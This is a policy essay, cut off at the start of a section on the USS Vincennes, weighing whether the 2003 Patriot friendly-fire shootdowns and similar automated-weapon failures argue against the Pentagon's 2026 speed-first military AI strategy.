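# Automated weapons that failed in service, and whether they count against fielding military AI fast

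## The argument for speed and the claim brought against it

In automated weapons, software does some of the work between detecting a target and firing at it. Armed forces have used them for decades. The AI policy group ARI (2026) writes in *Hands on the Trigger* that the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range and the Army's Patriot missile can, under set conditions, choose and engage a target without a person firing each shot.

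Some automated weapons have killed people they should have protected or left alone. The cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Critics of the Pentagon's current AI policy cite these shootdowns, often together with the Boeing 737 MAX, as warnings against hasty automation. Defenders of the policy answer that a military also loses people when it fields a defense late. Whether the accidents count against fielding AI fast depends on what the policy requires and what the critics claim.

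### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. Its premise is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Hegseth tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

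Hegseth does not define the last two words. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system does what people intend, but in an office memo it can also mean agreement among departments and policies. If he means it in the researchers' sense, he accepts systems that will sometimes do the wrong thing. The orders around the sentence fit that reading, because they loosen the checks that would find such faults. "Speed-first adoption" is a fair name for the resulting policy of fielding military AI as fast as possible and accepting defects, known or unknown, as the smaller risk.

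Hegseth's memo orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors that the newest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements". He lists "test and evaluation and certification" as a blocker, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. The memo contains no blanket waiver of testing, but the board can waive tests that the department requires and Congress has not written into law.

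The seven "pace-setting projects" include GenAI.mil, which gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models, and Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management up to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth sets the same pace for both, although defects in an office assistant and a targeting aid have very different consequences. He orders metrics for deployment velocity, cycle time, usage and mission impact. None measures errors directly, though a bad enough error would presumably show up under mission impact.

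### Reasons for speed

Rivals are adopting AI too, and some of them adapt faster. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) attributes the American shortfall to institutions rather than technology. He argues that scarcity pushes adversaries toward choices that make their weapons deadlier in practice than those well-funded Western procurement produces. He draws on strike data for the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and dives on it. If he is right, a force that waits for a finished product will face an enemy whose weapons are several versions ahead.

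Delay also leaves troops exposed. Hegseth has said that barriers such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The concern has merit, because a unit under missile attack this month gets no help from a defense that completes its trials next year. The deaths that follow never appear in an accident report on the defense, because it had not been fielded. In cyber operations, a single human approval step can create the danger. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that in some contexts the review that once looked prudent is now "the step that ensures we lose", though it concedes that the case is harder to make for weapons that kill. ARI, which wants more human control, acknowledges that a drone that needs permission to act is useless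 once the enemy jams its radio link.

The third reason is that militaries learn things from using a system that they can't learn from testing it. Testers try the conditions they can think of, and the enemy creates others. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, also sees lessons in how private companies release autonomous products and use feedback from users' experience in the next update. This works best where use is frequent and failures do little harm. A chatbot user can report a wrong answer the same afternoon, but an air-defense crew may wait months for its first real attack and may not survive if the system fails.

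Another argument for the policy comes from two of its critics, Jordan Kane, a former adviser at the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), they report that a single security authorization for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months. Frontier models change every few months, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that the version the reviewers examined is often obsolete by the time the authorization comes through.

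### The erosion claim

The erosion claim, made in reply to the argument for speed, is that fielding unreliable automation reduces a military's advantage instead of adding to it. Those who make this claim accept the Pentagon's goal but dispute the means, which distinguishes it from the moral and legal objections to autonomous weapons.

Kane and Chaudhry make the most interesting version of the claim against speed. They argue that a 30-day mandate leaves too little time for evaluation, so nobody maps the model's failure modes, the specific ways in which it goes wrong. Operators then discover the failures themselves, stop trusting the model and work around it. In the article's words, "systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field." The department has delivered the model quickly but lost the use of it. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that good testing would speed up adoption, since commanders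 field only what has passed a test they trust.

They call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, and they would make provisional security approval the default for fast-changing models. But they refuse to relax a separate check of whether a system does what its vendor claims and how it can fail. They doubt that the department can now carry out that check, because Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, made assurance one of its four pillars, but they write that it assigned assurance to no office and directed no money to it.

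Kane and Chaudhry's article also describes a second mechanism, automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. Language models produce fluent advice complete with exact coordinates, and Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to defer to it too readily. This is the opposite of bypassing, where operators trust the system too little. Both could happen, for instance if crews defer until the first visible disaster and then switch the system off, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Their historical precedent, the Patriot in 2003, is by their own account a case of too much trust. They offer no case of bypassing, and the heavy use of AI targeting software they describe in the 2026 war with Iran does not look like operators abandoning a tool. The bypass argument is plausible, but as published it is only a prediction.

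Autonomy is most useful when data arrive in bulk, decisions must be made in seconds and communications fail. ARI argues that in those same conditions, machine-learning models are most fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias, and no person is in a position to step in. Adversaries can worsen these problems by corrupting training data and supplying deceptive inputs. ARI therefore asks Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal engagement, and defends the rule as necessary "to preserve military effectiveness". But ARI would let commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defensive systems altogether. The exemption would cover much of air defense, where the best-known accidents happened.

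The systems in those accidents also differ from the ones now at issue. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, and engineers can trace afterwards why a given input produced a given output. Developers train a machine-learning model on examples, and nobody can read its decision rules off the code. ARI infers from this that the new systems will fail with less warning than the old ones. That may well be so, but the difference also means that the old accidents are evidence by analogy, and they bear more directly on how people and institutions handle automation than on how neural networks fail.

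### The dispute with Anthropic

The department has already pressed its case for unhindered adoption against one supplier. The January strategy rules out models whose terms of use limit lawful military applications, and it requires "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, held to two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He allowed that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense, and said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. He also said that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not held up adoption. The erosion claim carries some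 weight here because a seller is making it about its own product, but the statement offers no test results.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation for violating the company's First Amendment rights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. That designation still binds contractors, as National Law Review's *D.C.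 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets a limit on this use. It says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*).

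### How an automated air defense works

Most of the evidence on automated weapons in combat comes from air defense, and most air defenses go through the same steps. A Patriot battery, for example, has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. The radar detects objects in the air by sending out pulses and picking up the echoes. Software links successive echoes into a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, assigned number and classification.

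The software classifies the track using stored rules based on its speed, altitude, angle of descent and whether it stays within a corridor that commanders have set aside for friendly flights. It may classify the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery directly. If the system classifies the track as a threat, it computes an intercept and selects a launcher. The last step is engagement, the firing of the missile.

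A battery classifies aircraft partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange. The battery transmits a challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft returns the right reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or an outdated code.

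The crew can run the battery in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a human authorizes it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a human stops it. The radar and classification rules may be identical in both, but an operator's hesitation lets a missile through in semi-automatic mode and lets the battery fire in automatic mode. A crew that approves every recommendation without checking it has in effect turned semi-automatic mode into automatic mode.

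An air defense can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting when it should not, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. If the shot hits, the result is fratricide, the killing or destruction of one's own or allied forces. An error of omission is failing to act when it should, such as not engaging an incoming missile.

Lowering one kind of error tends to raise the other, because friendly aircraft and hostile missiles can look alike on radar. Suppose the software combines its evidence into one score per track, and the battery fires on every track above a threshold. Suppose the scores of friendly aircraft and of missiles follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with centers 2 apart. The numbers are invented, but the tradeoff exists wherever the curves overlap.

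| Firing threshold | Missiles missed (omission) | Friendly aircraft fired on (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, at the center of the friendly curve | 2% | 50% |
| Midway between the centers | 16% | 16% |
| High, at the center of the missile curve | 50% | 2% |

No firing threshold prevents both missed missiles and friendly fire, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the loss if a missile gets through, and *F* the loss if the battery shoots down a friend. Firing has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, the crew should fire when the probability is above one half. If the loss from a missile would be nine times as great, the crew should fire above one in ten. Even a crew that follows this rule correctly will sometimes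 hit a friend, so a single fratricide does not show that the threshold was wrong.

The number of each kind of error also depends on the mix of traffic. With 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles in the sky, a system at the midway setting would wrongly engage about 160 aircraft and miss fewer than two missiles. A side that already controls the air has more reason to fear firing on friendly aircraft than a side under bombardment does.

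Better evidence avoids the trade-off between the two errors, because it moves the two curves apart and makes both errors less likely. A sharper radar, a working IFF set or corrected software can provide it. Testing and quick software updates are both worthwhile when they lead to such improvements, so the trade-off does not by itself favor either side of the argument about speed.

### Three test questions

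A single accident with an automated weapon proves little, because the erosion claim consists of three separate assertions, and the accident can support one of them and contradict another.

The critics object to premature fielding, which means putting a system, or one mode of it, into use before its operators know how it fails. Whether an accident supports their objection depends on who knew about the defect when the system was fielded. If nobody had found it, the case supports more testing. If engineers had described it in a report that never reached the crew, the remedy is training, which need not delay fielding much. If commanders knew of the defect and judged it tolerable, they took the kind of risk that Hegseth recommends, and the accident shows only that such risks can turn out badly.

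One question is whether the failure reduced effectiveness by more than the system added. Answering it requires weighing the losses from the accident against the attacks that the system stopped or deterred. Wreckage is easy to count, but it is much harder to count the raids that an enemy never launched or the sorties lost because allied pilots no longer trusted the battery. Activity is also a poor measure of effectiveness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success.

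The case for slower fielding depends on whether it would have prevented the failure without causing unacceptable harm. Extra time helps find a defect only if somebody uses it to test the conditions in which the defect appears. Kane and Chaudhry stress that the Patriot was a mature, narrow system with decades of testing behind it, and infer that young, general-purpose models will do worse. The inference is reasonable, but the same fact weakens the case for delay, because if decades of testing did not prepare crews for the failure, a few more months might not have either. The harm from delay also includes whatever the enemy would have done in the meantime, such as an attack that gets through because a crew had its automation switched off or because a software fix came late.

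## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States and four partner countries deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, writes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. Within eleven days they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, and the pilot of a third aircraft fired on a battery that had locked its radar on him.

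### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their software compared the Tornado's flight path with stored rules and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

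This account comes from the RAF's board of inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, which let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. US Central Command, which ran the war, agreed. It found no negligence, disciplined nobody and attributed the mistake to the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

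The British board agreed that the transponder had failed, but it named several other causes. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode before the engines started, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge after that. It suspected a type of power failure that the cockpit did not always display. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without a working IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

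All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code as a second means of identification, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It also thought a crew with a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have recognized a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

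The software's rules for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had tried to cover the many types available worldwide. The board wrote that the rules should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. A Tornado returning to base at the published speed and height matched these rules. The planners who set that speed and height had not taken the locations of the Patriot batteries into account.

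The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. That would have been enough time to radio the neighboring battery. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, which would have been too short for a radio call, but he mentions the figure only in passing in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The board's estimate probably deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

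In the British account, the Patriot system classified the Tornado automatically, and the crew accepted the classification and decided to fire. A rule requiring human authorization for every shot would not have saved the aircraft. By the British estimate, the crew already had one minute, twelve times the five seconds that ARI wants Congress to guarantee.

McCarthy (2013) argues in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* that the usual search for a chain of failed parts misses how such accidents happen, because serious accidents can come from the way parts interact even when each part works as designed. A part did fail aboard the Tornado, but the fault would probably have been harmless if the battery had loaded the other codes or had a proper link to headquarters, and neither gap was a defect in the Patriot's software.

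### The F-16

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, believing it was an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board. The missile damaged the battery's radar, but AP reported no American casualties.

The battery's crew may not have been at their screens. UPI (2003), citing the Washington Post, reported that they had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was there to notice that the radar had locked on to a friendly aircraft. UPI published its report while the investigations were under way, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not address whether the crew was at the screens.

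Other pilots had similar encounters without firing. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on how aircrews reacted when Patriot radars locked on to them. More than a few dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), maneuvered violently and made frantic calls to AWACS radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. Nobody died, but the encounters distracted aircrews from their missions, and an assessment of the erosion claim should count that as a harm.

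### The F/A-18

Commanders had meanwhile changed how the batteries operated. A British group captain told his crews that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement," UPI reported. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes one change, in which the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system fired.

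On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the Information Coordination Center, the command post for the batteries, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident. The center ordered a launch, and two missiles were fired. White radioed that he could see them and was killed six seconds later.

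According to Hawley, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge at the center, wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and with a target already on the screen, the first launcher to reach ready would fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's wording, quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, partly supports Hawley because it describes an order that put the battery "to launch status" and does not mention an order to fire.

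The two accounts differ on what the radars detected. Central Command found that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track and that there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest Patriot missile, which turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight. In this account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and steered into White's aircraft, which was nearby. The difference affects the remedy. Better IFF might have protected an aircraft that the software had misclassified, but it could not have corrected a false track, because there was no transponder to answer.

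Both kinds of error seem to have occurred during the war. In a press account reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs described operators seeing ballistic missiles where nothing was flying and seeing friendly aircraft labeled as missiles. He was in one command post when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

The operators near Karbala may have counted one error as three confirmations. Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if the same cause would not make both wrong. Patriot batteries use the same classification logic, and if interference created the false track, it could have done so on both at once.

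Central Command told the Post that it planned no disciplinary action. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Both statements can be true if the Army did not follow the recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

### How automatic mode became normal

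One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's operators allowed an engagement, the computer ran the battle. That was a reasonable design for a nuclear war, in which few friendly aircraft would be near the targets and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are more ambiguous.

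Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He and his colleagues concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were "brittle," meaning they failed in situations the programmers had not foreseen. The mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement already under way. In its original guidance, the Army told units not to use the mode.

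From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, its crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because people could not work through such an engagement in time. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls, but the crews fired on no allied aircraft in that war. A likely reason, according to UPI, is that the batteries were under "weapons hold," the strictest firing rule, which allows a shot only in self-defense or on a specific order.

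Exercises had shown why such caution was sensible. UPI describes Green Flag, a 1988 exercise in which the military simulated jamming of IFF and radio. When friendly fighters strayed into the zones reserved for missiles, Patriot crews "fired" on them half the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent. Another exercise in 1993 mixed aircraft and air defenses in the same airspace, and the National Research Council later called the level of simulated fratricide unacceptably high.

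A simulation study presented in 1995 found that if Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing on aircraft that left their expected paths, fratricides would fall by 86 percent and no additional hostile aircraft would get through. Friendly aircraft that strayed near a Patriot stayed off course for 30 to 79 seconds, while every hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. But the wait works only for targets that the crew believes to be aircraft, and in 2003 both crews believed that they were shooting at missiles.

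The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War with more confidence in Patriot than its record justified. It first claimed 45 intercepts in 47 attempts, but in 1992 congressional auditors found strong evidence for a success rate of only 9 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles*. A software failure also let a Scud through at Dhahran. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of automatic mode and made the case to the people who developed the system and its training, but he "got nowhere." The Army then staffed its batteries with less experienced crews and shortened their training.

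Over the same years, a series of operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley writes that the developers did not fully correct the problem and that information about it never reached the crews' training or procedures. The developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but nobody tested that assumption. Crews practiced routines that the Army's own board later criticized as "rote drills," and the board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Their commanding general at Fort Bliss, Michael Vane, described the job in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

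Much of this account depends on Hawley, and it vindicates him. The 1992 paper remained unpublished until 2005, two years after the shootdowns it had predicted. Still, the Army board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and automation. Hawley also criticizes his own profession. When he reviewed two decades of Army human-factors assessments of Patriot, he found no discussion of operators losing effective control or of the training they would need to keep it. The official reviews were meant to pass on such evidence, but they omitted what was already in test results and one psychologist's drafts.

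### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance for ten months and found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly." Exercises had already shown this problem, and the board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Air-defense systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone." Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

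The board called Patriot "a substantial success" against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight intercepts as certain and the ninth as probable, and no missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The crews let six other Iraqi missiles go because they were heading for places where they would do no harm, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so they were not the hardest targets. But the evidence for these intercepts is much stronger than for those of 1991.

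American batteries made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore puts the fratricide rate at 18 percent, which Vane found unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot engaged about one in 20,500 friendly sorties, or 0.005 percent. Both rates are correct, and they differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

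Let *e* be the chance that a friendly sortie draws a false engagement, *S* the number of sorties and *T* the number of real missiles engaged. The share of engagements that are fratricides is *eS*/(*eS* + *T*). For Iraq this is 2/(2 + 9), or 18 percent. The share changes a great deal with the traffic even if the system stays the same, as the hypothetical cases below the first line show.

| Case | False engagements | Real missiles engaged | Share that are fratricides |
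|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Same sorties, ten times as many missiles | 2 | 90 | 2% |
| Same sorties and missiles, a tenth of the error rate | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| Same sorties, no missiles | 2 | 0 | 100% |

A heavier Iraqi attack would have lowered the 18 percent fratricide share as much as making Patriot ten times as accurate. The share is therefore a poor measure of how well the system worked, though it is a reasonable indication of the risk of using Patriot when friendly aircraft so heavily outnumber enemy missiles. It is also imprecise. If the two shootdowns were independent rare events, the true error rate could plausibly lie between one in 5,700 sorties and one in 170,000, and the share of fratricides between 3 and 45 percent.

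A sortie is also a crude unit, because many batteries could detect the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board puts the possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft in the millions, which makes the rate of wrongful shots around one in a million or lower. These figures describe the software, procedures and crews together. The software made more false classifications than there were wrongful shots, since people sometimes caught the error in time.

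The 18 percent also combines two different records. Crews were right nine times in ten when they fired at targets the system classified as ballistic missiles, but the one time they fired at a target it classified as an anti-radiation missile, they hit the Tornado. One case proves little by itself, but the circumstances also suggest that an anti-radiation classification was likely to be wrong. Aircraft carry most anti-radiation missiles, and according to UPI, Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, as telling the Los Angeles Times that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British."

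If real anti-radiation missiles were almost absent, most alarms in that category would be false even with a very accurate classifier. The expected losses made it easy to justify firing on ballistic tracks, but not on supposed anti-radiation missiles. The crew that fired on the Tornado could not know that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground for the whole war, but their commanders could have estimated the threat and set a stricter rule for that category, much as the British board said they should have.

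### Out of the fight

The strongest evidence for the erosion claim is what happened after White's death. The Air Force had operational control of Patriot units, and Hawley writes that it then barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for such a request, so the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight," even though the Army's radars, launchers and interceptors were still in place.

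This resembles the bypassing that Kane and Chaudhry predict, but the distrust came from a different organization than the excessive trust. Patriot's operators trusted the system too much. Later, the service whose pilots were exposed to its missiles stopped trusting it, and that service had the power to withdraw it.

Hawley cites no document for the withdrawal of authority, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention it. But he knew several of the officers involved, including the one who led the Army's inquiry. He writes that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, which would mean the withdrawal was more than a brief, angry reaction.

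The Air Force nevertheless did almost no harm in 2003 by giving up this defense, because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley attributes this to luck, but the timing suggests that it was partly foreseeable. The threat had nearly stopped by then, since Central Command had credited Patriot with eight of the war's nine intercepts by 27 March, six days before White's death.

The 41,000 sorties took place over about 30 days, about 16 of which remained after 2 April. At a steady pace, that leaves about 22,000 sorties. At one false engagement per 20,500 sorties, the Air Force could expect roughly one more fratricide if nothing changed. Withdrawing Patriot's authority was reasonable if the remaining missiles seemed likely to do less harm than the loss of one more friendly aircraft. If so, the Air Force was responding sensibly to a change in the traffic, and the withdrawal is weaker evidence that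 Patriot's defects had destroyed its value.

If a few dozen more missiles had still been coming, the same decision could have been disastrous, though the Air Force might then have decided differently. But a military that has seen its automated defense kill its own pilots may also overreact, and the United States had no chance in April 2003 to learn how much harm that would do.

### Whether "premature" fits a system fielded in 1984

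Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado, so its fielding was not premature in the ordinary sense. The term fits better when applied to its automatic mode and to what operators knew about it. Crews used that mode against ballistic missiles in 1991, under wartime pressure, and the Army then made it a normal way of operating without teaching them how it failed. Hawley describes a system that changed "by degrees" over 25 years, so there was never a single fielding decision at which someone had to ask whether the crews were ready for it.

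The critics' description fits the PAC-3 missile better. In four operational tests between February and May 2002, PAC-3s destroyed only two of five targets. Of the other five missiles that should have flown, one hit its target without destroying it, one missed and three never left the launcher. FlightGlobal reported that eleven earlier development tests had gone well and that the program planned to demonstrate its fixes in the summer and fall of the following year, but the war began before then. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, had issued its report on the new system in October 2002, so the results were available before the Army took PAC-3 to Iraq.

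The Army took a missile to war with known defects and incomplete fixes, which is an example of speed-first adoption. The decision led to no obvious failure. The Defense Science Board writes that the Army used both PAC-3 and the older PAC-2 successfully, although most engagements used PAC-2. UPI quotes the head of the Missile Defense Agency as saying that the batteries had fired four PAC-3s by 9 April. That is too few to show whether the problems of 2002 had gone away.

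The 2002 tests also measured a different kind of failure from the shootdowns in Iraq. The published results count missiles that failed to launch or failed to kill, not missiles fired at the wrong target. If Hawley is right about White's death, the PAC-3's seeker worked well but found the wrong object. A crew that had read the test results closely would have worried about missing an Iraqi missile and perhaps been quicker to fire.

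Thomas Christie, who ran the test office, complained in the introduction to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* that the pressures of war had put weapons in the field that year without adequate testing. He named four programs that had departed from their approved test requirements, but Patriot was not among them.

### Patriot and the three test questions

Testers knew about the misclassification before the war, and anyone who had followed the exercises knew about the weak IFF, but the crews did not know enough about either. The remedy for the Tornado shootdown was therefore to pass on what the Army already knew and train people to use it. In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, commanders had introduced the standby procedure at most ten days earlier, and the tactical director did not understand how it combined with automatic mode. That procedure, a safeguard, was the only thing they had clearly fielded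 too soon. They made the change within days, as Hegseth now wants, but nobody had tried it out first. A single rehearsal with a battery in automatic mode would probably have exposed the problem.

Whether the failures did more harm than Patriot prevented depends on what the nine missiles would have hit. Patriot saved more lives than the failures took if those missiles would have killed more than three people in total, or more than one for every three missiles. That seems likely for missiles aimed at areas commanders had chosen to defend, although some might have fallen harmlessly. The two lost aircraft, the damaged radar and the disrupted flights add to the harm but don't obviously reverse the result. The erosion claim is probably false for the war as it happened. It would have been true if Iraq had held back many missiles until after 2 April and the Air Force had left its restriction in place.

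Slower fielding would not have helped much. Keeping Patriot at home would have given up the nine intercepts, and more time had not led the Army to fix the problems its tests had already found. The shootdowns did not lead to a quick fix either. In 2005 and 2006 Hawley's team watched a unit train for and then carry out a test of new Patriot software and a new command post that resembled the one on Aegis ships. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems, and Hawley's team faced heavy pressure to support the release on the promise of later fixes.

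Restricting one function would have sacrificed far less protection than delaying the system. Commanders could have kept automatic engagement for ballistic missiles and required a second source of identification before anyone fired on a supposed anti-radiation missile. A Pentagon official told UPI that crews could set the system to screen out aircraft altogether while it watched for ballistic missiles. Iraq's aircraft never left the ground, so a stricter rule would have given up almost no protection, and it would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. It might not have saved White, because the system had labeled his track as a ballistic missile, a label that was usually correct.

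## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 Will Rogers, captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Unlike the software that the Patriot crews trusted in 2003, the ship's computers were right and tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew believed that an enemy fighter was descending to attack them.

Iran and Iraq were then attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting some tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the US military revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

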